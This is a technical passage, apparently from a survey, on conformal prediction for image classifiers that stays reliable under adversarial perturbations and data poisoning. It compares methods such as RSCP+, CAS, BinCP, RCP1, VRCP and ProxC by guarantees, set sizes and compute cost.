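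Their own certificates are the pointwise ones described earlier, which prove that poisoning cannot remove labels from a particular prediction set, or that it cannot add any. The adversary may add an example, delete one, or change a label, and each of these counts as one change. Altering an image counts as two changes because it is treated as a deletion and an addition.

To limit the effect of poisoned training data, Scholten and Günnemann divide the training set into parts and train a classifier on each. A label's score depends on the share of classifiers that vote for it. They assign each image to a part using only the image itself, such as the sum of its pixel values, so adding one example does not move the others. If 60 of 100 classifiers vote for "cat", four poisoned training examples can change that count by at most four.

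The method also splits the calibration data into parts, each of which gives its own threshold and prediction set for the new image. The final set contains the labels that appear in enough of these sets. With 22 parts and 90% coverage, a label must appear in at least 18. One poisoned calibration example affects only one part, so a label that appears in all 22 sets is certain to stay in the final set with up to four poisoned examples, but not with five. A label that appears in none is certain to stay out with up to 17 poisoned examples.

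The results on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 calibration images, reflect this asymmetry. With four poisoned calibration examples, the method certified that no label could be removed for over 93% of test images. With 15, it certified that no label could be added for over 87%. The average set size was 0.94, so at least 6% of the sets were empty, and these count toward the first figure because they have no labels to remove.

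Scholten and Günnemann also state that these combined sets keep the chosen coverage on clean data. Their proof outline treats the number of sets containing the true label as binomial, which would be correct if the sets missed it independently. But all the sets are for the same image, so their misses are not independent, and the claim can fail when the parts are small. If each of the 22 parts has nine examples, the minimum for 90% coverage, then each threshold is the lowest of nine scores and each separate set has 90% coverage. The true label enters the final set only if its score reaches at least 18 of the 22 thresholds, which happens about 84% of the time. In the experiments, each part had about 45 examples, and measured coverage was 90.2%. The certificates against poisoning do not depend on the coverage claim.

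Poisoned training data are harder to defend against because they can change both the scores of the new image and the thresholds. With 100 classifiers, each trained on about 500 images, the average set grew to 3.18 labels. When the adversary could poison four of the 50,000 training examples, the method certified for just over 34% of test images that no label could be removed from the set. When the adversary could poison three training examples and three calibration examples, the share was just over 31%, and sets averaged 3.41 labels.

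## Computing robust conformal sets

Gendler and colleagues' guarantee holds for exact average scores, but a defender can only estimate those averages from a limited number of noisy copies of the input. Accounting for the estimation error made the sets so large that researchers looked for better methods, including some that need only one noisy copy or none.

### Correcting for sampling error

Smoothing guarantees that an attack of size r changes Φ⁻¹ of the exact average score by at most r/σ. Φ⁻¹ of the estimated score can change by more, because each estimate uses its own random noise. In *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, Yan, Romano and Weng pointed out this gap and proposed a corrected method, RSCP+.

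RSCP+ uses the estimate as the conformity score. A conformity score may be random as long as the defender computes it the same way for calibration and test inputs, so coverage on clean inputs needs no correction. Under attack, the proof uses the exact averages to relate the estimate for the clean input to the estimate for the received input.

Suppose each estimate uses N noisy copies and all scores lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, an estimate is too high by more than

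b = √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

with probability at most β, and the same holds for estimates that are too low. Let t be the ordinary threshold. If the estimate for the clean input is at least t, the exact clean average is at least t − b. The attack can lower this average to Φ(Φ⁻¹(t − b) − r/σ) at worst, and the estimate for the received input can be lower by another b. The defender therefore returns every label whose estimate is at least

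Φ(Φ⁻¹(t − b) − r/σ) − b.

Each of the two estimates can be wrong by more than b with probability β, so the defender chooses t for a coverage of 1 − α + 2β.

In the earlier example with t = 0.60 and r/σ = 0.5, the threshold fell to 0.40, which at most two labels could reach. With 256 noisy copies and β = 0.001, b is 0.116 and the corrected threshold is 0.18, which up to five labels could reach. With 10,000 copies, b shrinks to 0.019 and the threshold is 0.37, which again at most two labels could reach.

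The correction is most harmful when the ordinary threshold is low. If t is smaller than b, the corrected threshold drops to zero, and the set contains every label even if the adversary changes nothing. About a tenth of true labels score below a 90% threshold, so the threshold can be very small when there are hundreds of labels. Yan and colleagues found that RSCP+ with ordinary scores often returned the full list of labels.

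Bernstein's inequality is sometimes tighter than Hoeffding's because it takes into account how much the noisy scores vary. For 10,000 copies whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, it reduces the error allowance from 0.019 to about 0.004. Yan and colleagues found that it helped little on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but sometimes significantly on ImageNet, probably because most of ImageNet's 1,000 labels have scores that stay close to zero.

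### Moving scores away from the threshold

Lowering a threshold adds wrong labels to the prediction sets as well as true ones. How much the sets grow depends on how many scores lie just below the old threshold. If 8% of true labels score between the old and new thresholds, coverage on clean inputs rises from 90% to 98%, and many wrong labels probably enter the sets too. If only 2% do, coverage rises to 92%.

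Yan and colleagues therefore transform the scores so that few of them lie near the threshold. They first replace each score with its rank among the true-label scores of a separate tuning set, which spreads the scores evenly between 0 and 1. They then apply a steep S-shaped curve centred near the threshold, which pushes scores above the threshold towards 1 and scores below it towards 0. Because the order of the scores stays the same, ordinary conformal prediction would return the same sets.

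The defender has to transform the score of each noisy copy before averaging. The smoothing bound holds for the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, so it still holds for the average of the transformed scores. Stretching the averages themselves could make them change faster than the bound allows.

Yan and colleagues also proposed a training method to make robust sets smaller. With these changes, sets were up to 4.36 times smaller than the corrected baseline's on CIFAR-10, 5.46 times smaller on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet. If the baseline returned every label in these cases, the new sets contained about 2.3, 18 and 59 labels, respectively.

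These experiments used 5,250 of 10,000 labelled test images for tuning and calibration, which Zargarbashi and Bojchevski consider unrealistic when labelled data are scarce. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with about 380 labelled images, 200 of them for tuning. The transformation still worked, but their own method, described below, gave smaller sets.

### Using the whole distribution of noisy scores

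RSCP+ uses only the average of the noisy scores. The worst case for a given average is a score that is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. If a label's noisy scores all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, that worst case is impossible, but RSCP+ cannot rule it out from the average alone.

CAS, which Zargarbashi and colleagues published in 2024, rules it out by measuring how often the noisy scores reach each of several levels. Divide the range from 0 to 1 at levels 0 = b₀ < b₁ < … < b_m = 1, and let P_j be the share of noisy copies with a score of at least b_j. Whether a score reaches a given level is a yes-or-no question, so the ordinary smoothing bound applies to each P_j. Adding up the levels gives a lower bound on the average score under attack:

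Σ_j (b_j − b_{j−1}) Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_j) − r/σ).

For example, suppose that a label scores 0.4 on half of the noisy copies and 0.6 on the other half, and r/σ = 0.5. The average is 0.5, and the bound based on the average alone lets an attack reduce it to 0.31. The bound with levels at 0.4 and 0.6 also uses the fact that every copy scores at least 0.4. An attack can then only reduce the share of copies that score 0.6, from 0.5 to no less than 0.31, so the average stays above 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.31 = 0.46. If the scores were 0 and 1 instead, both bounds would be 0.31.

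On CIFAR-10, using CAS to lower the threshold was faster and gave smaller sets than using it to enlarge the sets at test time. Without the sampling correction, CAS gave smaller sets than the original method at every radius. On ImageNet and the citation graph Cora-ML, the original method's sets were two or three times as large at some radii.

Correcting CAS for sampling error requires bounding the score distribution of every calibration example and the average score of every label for the new input. These bounds must all hold at once, so Zargarbashi and colleagues give each one a share of the allowed error probability. Their experiments used 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

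Even so, the correction could make prediction sets much larger. In the earlier experiment in which an adversary could alter every calibration image, it raised the average set size from 4.5 to 7.3 labels at a radius of 0.25, and from 2.47 to 3.17 at a radius of 0.12. That experiment concerned poisoned calibration data, but it used the same kind of lower bound on calibration scores.

The correction loosens the bound more at large radii because the smoothing bound magnifies errors in shares close to 1. Suppose 2,000 noisy copies all score at least 0.9. With an error probability of 0.00001, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which CAS uses to bound the whole distribution at once, still allows about 5% of all possible noise to give a score of 0. With r/σ = 2, an attack could increase that 5% to 65%, so the lower bound on the average score is only about 0.31.

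### Turning scores into votes

BinCP, introduced by Zargarbashi and Bojchevski in 2025, avoids most of this loss by tracking a single share that is not close to 1. The defender first fixes a vote share p (0.6 in the image experiments). For each calibration image, the defender scores the true label on many noisy copies and finds the highest level that at least 60% of the scores reach. This level is a valid conformity score because the defender computes it the same way for every example. Split conformal prediction then turns the levels into a threshold τ.

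For a new image, a label gets one vote from each noisy copy on which it scores at least τ. The ordinary set contains the labels with votes from at least 60% of the copies. An attack could lower a vote share of 0.6 to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − r/σ) at worst. For r/σ = 0.5, this is 0.40, so the robust set contains every label with votes from at least 40% of the copies.

This calculation is the only certificate BinCP needs, because the worst case for a vote share depends only on the share and r/σ. Bounding the vote share of each calibration image separately would give the same threshold, because a higher share always has a higher worst case and the images would stay in the same order. Enlarging the sets at test time instead would also give the same result, because the upper bound on a vote share is the inverse of the lower bound.

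Computing only one certificate saves little time when the bound is a simple formula, because running the network on the noisy copies takes nearly all of the time. BinCP's larger advantage is that it needs fewer copies. Because it counts yes-or-no votes, it can use the Clopper–Pearson limits described in the first section, which are usually tighter than Hoeffding's or Bernstein's bounds on averages. For simulated scores with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, Clopper–Pearson with 100 samples was more precise than Bernstein with 250 when the voting threshold was at least 0.6.

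The smoothing bound also magnifies errors less at a vote share of 0.6. With 2,000 copies and an error probability of 0.00001, allowing for sampling error reduces the share from 0.6 to about 0.55. With r/σ = 2, this lowers the threshold only from 4.0% of the votes to 3.0%. Experiments on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, 2,000 copies and a coverage target of 90% are consistent with this explanation. At r = 0.5, CAS returned 7.82 labels on average and BinCP returned 3.48. At r = 0.06, where the bound magnifies errors less, the averages were 2.05 and 1.84.

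CAS was also more sensitive to the noise used in training. When the network was trained with σ = 0.12 but the defender smoothed with σ = 0.25, CAS returned all ten labels at r = 0.06, while BinCP returned 4.9. On ImageNet, with a target of 90% and 2,000 copies, CAS returned all 1,000 labels, while BinCP's sets were not much larger than without the sampling correction. The difference is likely due to the number of labels, since each label needs its own bound with a correspondingly small error probability.

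Zargarbashi and Bojchevski emphasise that BinCP gives small sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150 copies, where earlier methods used around 10,000. We can estimate how much this reduction enlarges the sets from a later experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, BinCP returned about 3.1 labels with 150 copies, compared with 2.4 with 2,000 copies in the original paper. CAS returned 2.8 with 2,000 copies. BinCP therefore gives sets of roughly the same size as CAS with a thirteenth of the copies, but its sets get smaller with more copies.

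With too few copies, the sets are useless because they include every label. If a label gets no votes from 150 copies, its true vote share could still be as high as 7%, with an error probability of 0.00001. Once an attack could push the threshold below that level, the defender has to return every label, even those with no votes. In the experiment with σ = 0.25, this happened at r = 0.5. Even at r = 0.06, BinCP returned all ten labels with 30 copies, but 40 copies reduced the average to about 3.5.

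BinCP also works with unbounded scores, such as logits, whereas RSCP+ and CAS require bounded ones. In practice, the network's probabilities gave smaller sets than logits. For attacks measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute changes, the defender can use a special pattern of uniform noise that has finitely many possible values and run the network on the input with each one applied. The vote shares are then exact and need no correction for sampling error, and the sets were significantly smaller than with Gaussian noise.

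### One noisy copy

RCP1 (Zargarbashi et al., 2025) does not use the average or the distribution of the noisy scores, so it does not need to estimate them. The defender adds noise to each calibration image once, computes the score of its true label, and finds the threshold in the usual way, but for a higher coverage level. For a new image, the defender again adds noise once and returns every label whose score reaches the threshold.

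The higher coverage makes up for what an attack can take away. If the target is 1 − α, the defender calibrates for

1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ).

For α = 0.1 and r/σ = 0.5, this is about 96.3%. Lowering 96.3% by the smoothing bound gives exactly 90%.

It is not obvious that the bound applies here, because smoothing limits the change at one image, while 96.3% is an average over images. Fix the threshold, and let β be the probability that the set for a particular clean image contains the true label, where only the noise on that image is random. Some images have a β close to 1, and others a much lower one. An attack on an image can reduce its β to

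c(β) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ),

but no further. Coverage under attack is therefore at least the average of c(β), and the proof requires this average to be at least c(0.963) = 0.90.

Because c is convex, meaning that its slope increases with β, the average of c(β) over the images is never less than c applied to the average β. For a given average, the worst case for the defender is therefore that all images have the same β. If all images had β = 0.963, an attack could reduce the average to 90%. If half had β = 1 and the other half had β = 0.925, the average would still be about 96.3%, but an attack could not affect the first half and could reduce the second half to 0.826 at worst, so the average under attack would be at least 91.3%.

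The convexity follows from the worst-case argument behind smoothing. To find c(β), the adversary fills a region of total probability β, starting with the points that become least likely after the shift. Each additional piece has a higher ratio of new to old probability than the pieces before it, so c rises at an increasing rate. The same argument works for other kinds of noise. Convexity also explains why CAS, which applies c to the share at each level and then averages the results, improves on the older bound, which applies c to the average share, at least when the levels are close together.

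For Laplace noise with scale λ and an ℓ1 attack of size r, the probability that the set misses the true label grows by at most a factor of e^(r/λ). The published derivation has 2 in place of e, which would understate the growth. With α = 0.1 and r/λ = 0.5, the defender would calibrate for a miss rate of 6.1%, or 93.9% coverage.

### What coverage over the noise means

With BinCP and CAS, an attack cannot remove a label that belongs to the exact clean set. This lemma underlies the conservative set and, apart from sampling error, holds for each input. RCP1's guarantee covers only the average over test cases and noise draws, so the true label may be in the set for a clean input and missing after an attack.

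In the example with two kinds of images, an attack could reduce the inclusion probability from 92.5% to 82.6% for half of the images. The smoothing bound limits this reduction for each image, but the defender does not know an unlabelled image's β, so cannot tell which half it belongs to. Zargarbashi and colleagues list the randomness of RCP1's sets as its main limitation. For the same image, set size varied considerably more between runs than with BinCP at 150 copies.

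RCP1 can also run out of calibration data. As r/σ grows, the coverage the defender must calibrate for approaches 100%, and split conformal prediction can only reach such levels with many examples. For a target of 90%, the requirements are:

| r/σ | Calibrated coverage | Calibration examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 26 |
| 1 | 98.9% | 88 |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | about 370 |
| 2 | 99.95% | about 1,900 |

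With fewer examples than this, the procedure has to return every label. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the calibration set was 10% of 2,048 images, or about 205. With σ = 0.25, the sets averaged 4.2 labels at r = 0.25 but contained all ten at r = 0.37, where the method would have needed about 340 examples. More calibration data could have prevented this, but better scores could not. More noise could also have prevented it, since with σ = 0.5 the sets averaged 4.5 labels at r = 0.37.

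RCP1 also extends to conformal risk control, which limits an expected loss such as the share of true labels that a set misses. Smoothing gives an upper bound on how far an attack can raise the average loss, so the defender calibrates for a lower loss. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, where the classifier marks pixels that might belong to a car and may miss at most 15% of car pixels on average. For r = 0.06 and σ = 0.25, the defender calibrates for a miss rate of about 10%. The marked area grew from 8.3% of the image to 11.0%, while cars covered 5.4%. For pedestrians, who covered 1.6%, it grew from 18.9% to 25.2%. These results come from a single run with 100 calibration images. A multi-label classifier could use the same rule, with missed labels in place of missed pixels.

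### Verified networks

The alternatives to smoothing bound the network's own scores. VRCP, a method by Jeary and colleagues, uses a neural-network verifier, which computes limits on the network's outputs over the whole perturbation ball. The defender can use these limits to enlarge the set for each received input or to lower the threshold during calibration.

For the first version, suppose that a received image has logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for fox and −1.0 for dog, which give probabilities of 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. With a threshold of 0.41, the ordinary set is {cat}. If the verifier proves that each logit is within 0.3 of these values for every possible clean image, the probability of fox is highest when the logits are 1.7 for cat, 1.8 for fox and −1.3 for dog. This gives 0.51, so fox joins the set. Dog can reach only 0.05 and stays out. There may be no single image that produces all three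 of these logits, which is one reason the sets can be larger than necessary.

VRCP uses no random noise, so it has no sampling error and always gives the same set for the same input. It works for any perturbation ball the verifier can handle, including balls in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms (the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel). It also covers regression, where the network predicts a number and the conformal set is an interval. For example, if the network predicts a temperature of 20 degrees and the ordinary interval extends 2 degrees either side, that interval is [18, 22]. If the verifier shows that the prediction for the clean input could be anywhere from 19.5 to 20.8, the robust interval is [17.5, 22.8]. RCP1 can handle regression too, because it certifies the probability of coverage and not the scores of separate labels.

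However, verifiers are efficient only for some types of network and for small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Jeary and colleagues reported sets of about 4.45 labels at r = 0.02. According to Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, BinCP's sets were less than half that size at the same radius. With σ = 0.25 and a coverage target of 95%, BinCP's sets averaged 4.56 labels at r = 0.5, a radius 25 times as large. The networks also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the certificate. BinCP used a ResNet-110 trained on noisy images, a network that would be hard to verify.

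### Lipschitz-bounded networks

The calculation is much simpler for a network with a known Lipschitz constant. If each logit changes by at most L times the distance the input moves, an attack of size r can change it by at most Lr. The defender can use the logit, or any increasing function of it alone, as the conformity score and lower the threshold on the logit by Lr. In the example above, suppose the ordinary threshold is a logit of 1.7, L = 1 and r = 0.3. The robust threshold is then 1.4, and the set is again {cat, fox}.

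*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* uses this approach, which needs only one pass through the network per input and no verifier. However, the developer must first train the network so that L is small and known.

A known Lipschitz constant L also makes it easy to assess ordinary conformal sets under attack. At the ordinary threshold q, a true label is certain to stay in the set under an attack of size r if its clean logit is at least q + Lr. The defender can score the true labels of a new labelled sample once, then use those scores to compute the share certain to stay in the set for every r.

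To make the whole curve valid at once, the defender needs a bound on the entire distribution of scores, such as the DKW inequality. For 1,000 new examples and 99% confidence, DKW lowers the curve by 4.8 percentage points everywhere. If 780 of the true labels remain in their prediction sets at some radius, coverage there is at least 73.2%. A bound for that radius alone gave about 75%, so the guarantee for every radius is about two points lower.

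### Set sizes and running times

The target for all the results below is 90% coverage under attack. Clean coverage is the measured share of unattacked images whose prediction set contains the true label, and passes are the number of times the network runs on each image.

| Dataset, model | Method | σ | Radius | Passes | Clean coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | CAS | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2,000 | 97.9% | 2.79 |
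| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | BinCP | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2,000 | 96.9% | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | RCP1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 99.0% | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | CAS | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 98.7% | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | BinCP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 98.0% | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | RCP1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 99.0% | 5.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | RCP1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 96.4% | 34.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | RCP1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 98.9% | 98.5 |

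The CAS and BinCP rows with the same radius are comparable because they come from the same experiment. The RCP1 rows for CIFAR-10 come from a later paper that used the same kind of noise-trained network but selected its own images, so small differences mean little. The gap of almost two labels between RCP1 and BinCP is too large for the choice of images to explain. Set sizes on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are not comparable, because ImageNet has 1,000 labels and CIFAR-10 has ten.

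Some of the gap comes from using the same σ for both methods. At r = 0.25, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 reduced RCP1's average set size from 4.18 to 3.74 but increased BinCP's from 2.39 to 2.84. More noise enlarges the sets by making images harder to recognise, but for RCP1 it also lowers the calibrated coverage from 98.9% to 96.3%, which shrinks the sets by more.

BinCP no longer produces smaller sets than RCP1 when it uses fewer passes. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that BinCP needed about 70 to 110 noisy copies on CIFAR-10, and 64 to 128 on ImageNet, to match RCP1's set size. They do not claim that RCP1 is better when computing time is unlimited.

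The difference in time is greatest for large models. One ImageNet classifier first removes noise with a diffusion model of 552 million parameters, then labels the result with a vision transformer of 305 million. On a single H100 graphics processor, RCP1 would take less than three minutes to process 5,000 images, while BinCP with 128 copies would take almost six hours. With a fixed amount of computation, a defender can therefore use a much better classifier with RCP1 than with BinCP. In the ImageNet experiments, RCP1 with this classifier took less time than BinCP with many passes of a ResNet-50, and RCP1's sets were competitive in size.

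RCP1 also gave smaller sets than VRCP and the Lipschitz method on CIFAR-10 at small radii, when each method used one pass. But Zargarbashi and colleagues ran RCP1 with a diffusion model and a pretrained vision transformer, and compared the results with published figures for other networks. Part of the advantage is due to the larger classifier, although one advantage of smoothing is that it works with any classifier.

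An average can hide large differences in set size between images. On ImageNet at r = 0.25, RCP1's sets averaged 34 labels, but 29% of them had at most five. At r = 0.5, they averaged 98 labels, and 16% had at most five. Zargarbashi and colleagues also measured coverage separately for the small sets from the vision transformer and found that it was above 90%.

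## Guarantees that hold on average or against particular attacks

Robust conformal sets are large partly because they must allow for every perturbation in the ball, including many that no attacker would find. Some researchers therefore weaken the guarantee by replacing the adversary with random noise or a list of known attacks. Others keep the adversary but tolerate a small share of wrongly approved inputs.

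### Most perturbations instead of all

Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, require coverage only for a random perturbation. Let δ be a perturbation of length at most r, from a known distribution that does not depend on the image or its label. Probabilistically robust coverage means that

Pr[ Y ∈ C(X + δ) ] ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability is over both the test case and δ. Ordinary robust coverage has "for every δ" inside the brackets, so it implies this condition for any distribution on the ball.

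Coverage can be high under random perturbations even when it is zero in the worst case. Suppose that moving any CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 in one particular direction removes its true label from the set, while movement in other directions has no effect. An adversary with r = 0.125 can do this to every image, so worst-case coverage is zero. But a random perturbation of length 0.125 is spread over all 3,072 dimensions of the image and typically moves it by only about 0.002 in the harmful direction. Reaching 0.05 would take a deviation 22 times the standard deviation, so coverage under random perturbations is practically the same as on clean images.

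Ghosh and colleagues' method uses two quantiles. For each calibration image, the defender scores the true label on many randomly perturbed copies and finds the highest level that a share 1 − α̃ of these scores reach. The threshold is then the highest value that a share 1 − α + s of the images' levels reach. The defender chooses s between 0 and α in advance, and α̃ follows from

(1 − α + s)(1 − α̃) = 1 − α.

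With α = 0.1 and s = 0.05, at least 95% of images keep their true label in the prediction set under at least 94.7% of perturbations, which gives overall coverage of at least 90%. The method works with any conformity score and needs no extra passes through the network at test time.

If s = 0, then α̃ = 0, and each image's level is its lowest score over all perturbations, as in worst-case calibration. But the experiments used only 128 random perturbations per image, and the lowest score among these can be far above the lowest score in the ball. The sampled method therefore does not provide a certificate even when s = 0.

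The proof also assumes exact quantiles, but the defender can only estimate them, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. A simpler procedure satisfies the average condition exactly. The defender perturbs each calibration image once at random and applies split conformal prediction to the results. The perturbed calibration and test images are exchangeable, so coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of examples. Unlike this procedure, the two-level method limits how many images can have their true label omitted from the prediction set under a substantial share of perturbations.

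With a coverage target of 90%, the worst-case method of Gendler and colleagues returned sets of about 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet for one common score. Ghosh and colleagues report that their sets had about 20 fewer labels on average, but this experiment used networks trained on clean images, which work poorly with smoothing. When Ghosh and colleagues used networks trained on noisy images and attacked the test images with projected gradient descent, their sets were still more than 10 labels smaller, with coverage within about two percentage points of the target. This result does not show how the sets would perform under other attacks.

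A further theorem allows the perturbations to have a different distribution at test time. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. The defender can compensate by reducing α̃ by d, but only if d is at most α. If an adversary always chooses the single worst perturbation, d is 1 and the theorem gives no protection.

Ghosh and colleagues report that allowing for d = 0.1 maintained coverage even when they calibrated with perturbations of length up to 0.125 and tested with lengths up to 1, 2 or 3. The theorem cannot explain this, because if test lengths are uniform between 0 and 1, 87.5% of the perturbations are longer than any used in calibration, so d is at least 0.875.

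Probabilistic coverage suits disturbances that nobody chooses, such as sensor noise, provided the defender can sample from the noise that will occur in use.

### Calibrating on attacked examples

Another approach is to guarantee coverage against one known attack. Let a(x, y) be the perturbed input that the attack produces from an input x with true label y. The guarantee is

Pr[ Y ∈ C(a(X, Y)) ] ≥ 1 − α.

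A defender can obtain a coverage guarantee against a particular attack by running that attack on every calibration example and applying split conformal prediction to the resulting scores. If the adversary uses the same attack at the same strength, the attacked calibration and test examples are exchangeable, so the usual conformal coverage theorem applies.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, study what happens when the calibration and test attacks differ in strength. They find that coverage rises with the strength of the calibration attack. A stronger calibration attack lowers the calibration scores and therefore the threshold. The lower threshold enlarges the prediction sets, so coverage against any fixed test attack cannot fall.

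The second theorem gives the range of attack strengths at test time for which coverage stays close to the target. Suppose that, near the target, each increase of 1/255 in the allowed change per pixel lowers coverage by one percentage point. A defender who calibrates at 8/255 for 90% coverage then gets between 88% and 92% against attacks from 6/255 to 10/255. Calibrating at 16/255 moves this range to between 14/255 and 18/255. In the theorem, the range keeps the same length, which depends on the tolerance and on how sensitive the scores are. But in the experiments, the range widened as the calibration attack grew stronger, perhaps because the theorem is an approximation for small attacks.

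The experiments used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which calculates once how each pixel affects the loss, then changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that increases it. As expected, coverage rose with calibration strength on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and MNIST. Adversarial training made the sets substantially smaller.

In a preliminary trial on CIFAR-100, Qian and Xing found that Gendler and colleagues' method lost coverage against an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The method's guarantee applies only within a specified ℓ2 distance, so this result does not contradict it. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, about 14 times the radius that Gendler and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

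Calibrating on attacked examples gives no guarantee against other attacks in the same ball. In the first section's example with ten calibration scores, suppose the known attack lowers every true-label score by 0.1. The threshold falls from 0.41 to 0.31, and nine of the ten attacked scores still reach it. If another attack in the ball lowers every score by 0.3, only seven reach it. Projected gradient descent, for example, is often stronger than FGSM because it recalculates the harmful direction after each small step. Nothing in the calibration data shows whether a stronger attack exists. If the network's gradients are obscured, the calibration attack may be weak, which makes the threshold too high.

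### Taking the safest threshold from a list

A defender who does not know which attack to expect can prepare for several. In *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024) train a separate model against each attack they consider, including FGSM, projected gradient descent and SPSA. SPSA does not need the network's weights because it estimates the harmful direction from trial changes to the input.

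The defender calibrates a threshold under each attack on the list and keeps the one that gives the largest sets. This is the highest threshold when lower scores are better, as in Luo and colleagues' paper, and the lowest when the scores are conformity scores. These sets contain every label that the other thresholds would admit, so coverage is at least 1 − α whichever of the listed attacks the adversary uses.

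This argument assumes that the adversary chooses the attack without looking at the image. An adversary who chooses the attack for each image can do more damage, as in the earlier example of brightening and darkening. If each of three attacks removes the true label for a different tenth of images, this adversary can lower coverage from 90% to 70%. The defender can prevent this by running all the attacks on each calibration image and calibrating on each image's lowest score. Coverage then holds even if the adversary uses the most harmful attack on the list for each image, but an attack outside the list can still break it.

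Luo and colleagues then treat the choice of model as a zero-sum game in which the attacker tries to enlarge the sets and the defender tries to keep them small. Suppose model A returns 2 labels on average under the first attack and 5 under the second, while model B returns 4 and 3. Always using B limits the average to 4 under either attack. Using A for a random quarter of inputs and B for the rest limits it to 3.5. In experiments on three collections of medical images, the best strategy was often to use a single robust model. A strategy found this way is optimal only for the attacks and models included in the game.

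A list of attacks may be enough when the defender controls how inputs can change, for example when every uploaded image passes through one of a few known filters. A list is also useful during development, because a known attack that breaks coverage shows a real weakness.

### Approving predictions with a cheap check

ProxC, which Zargarbashi and colleagues introduced in 2026, certifies single labels. It protects against every perturbation in the ball, but it limits errors only on average over inputs. It uses a computationally intensive certificate, such as randomized smoothing, during calibration and replaces it with a check that needs little compute at test time.

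An error is a false approval, which occurs when an attack has changed the prediction and the check approves it anyway. If f(x) is the predicted label, the guarantee is

E[ max over x̃ in B(X) of 1{f(x̃) ≠ f(X)} · Pr(the check approves x̃) ] ≤ α.

The indicator 1{…} is 1 if the prediction has changed and 0 otherwise. The maximum is inside the average, so the adversary may choose the worst perturbation for each input. However, the average is over inputs, calibration sets and the noise in the check, so with α = 0.05 the check could always approve changed predictions for a particular 5% of images and still satisfy the guarantee. A smoothing certificate would reject those images, apart from rare sampling errors.

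The check adds noise to the received image once and approves the predicted label if the network's score for that label exceeds a threshold λ. To choose λ, the defender first runs the smoothing certificate on a set of clean images, which need no labels. Certified images cannot produce false approvals, so the defender only has to limit how often the check approves uncertified ones.

An attack can also make the check more likely to approve. As in RCP1, the smoothing bound limits this effect on average, and the defender compensates by calibrating for a stricter error rate,

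Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

For α = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7%. With 500 calibration images, conformal risk control then allows the check to approve at most 12 images that smoothing failed to certify.

The following table gives the share of ImageNet images that each method approved, using a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.05.

| Radius | Randomized smoothing | ProxC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
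| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | No valid threshold |

To certify an image, smoothing needed 1,950 passes and ProxC needed one. Both used another 50 passes to choose the label, for totals of 2,000 and 51. At r = 0.14, ProxC approved the correct label on 48.5% of images, between the earlier figures for smoothing (56.1%) and LipNeXt (41.2%). LipNeXt also needs only one pass, and its guarantee holds for each input.

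More computation during calibration can improve the results at larger radii. With a vision transformer and 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image, a variant of ProxC approved 49.8% of images at r = 0.5, compared with 37.5% for the basic method. The check at test time still needed only one noisy copy.

The defender can also run the full certificate whenever the check rejects an image. This raised the share of approved images at r = 0.14 to 72.4%, slightly more than with smoothing alone, because the check approved some images that smoothing could not certify. Zargarbashi and colleagues report 829 passes per image, although the check's approval rate of 56.1% implies about 907. The false-approval bound still applies, because the defender does not run the full certificate on images the check has approved.

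### Which inputs the average hides

The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. If the check approves 56% of inputs, about 9% of approvals could be wrong within that limit. At r = 0.5, where it approves only 29%, up to 17% could be. On clean ImageNet images at r = 0.14, 2.3% of all images, or about 4% of approvals, passed the check without a smoothing certificate. Many of these uncertified predictions may be stable, so even the 4% may overstate the danger.

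These cases are unevenly distributed. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, about 6% of approved images lacked a smoothing certificate, but the share was 12% for cats, 12% for deer, and about 10% to 11% for images that scored just above λ. An adversary who can choose which photograph to submit could concentrate on these groups.

Resubmitting an image may also help the adversary, because the check uses fresh noise each time. If a changed prediction passes the check on 10% of noise draws, the probability that it passes at least once in 20 attempts is 88%. The guarantee applies to each submission separately, so a system that lets users retry would need additional protection.

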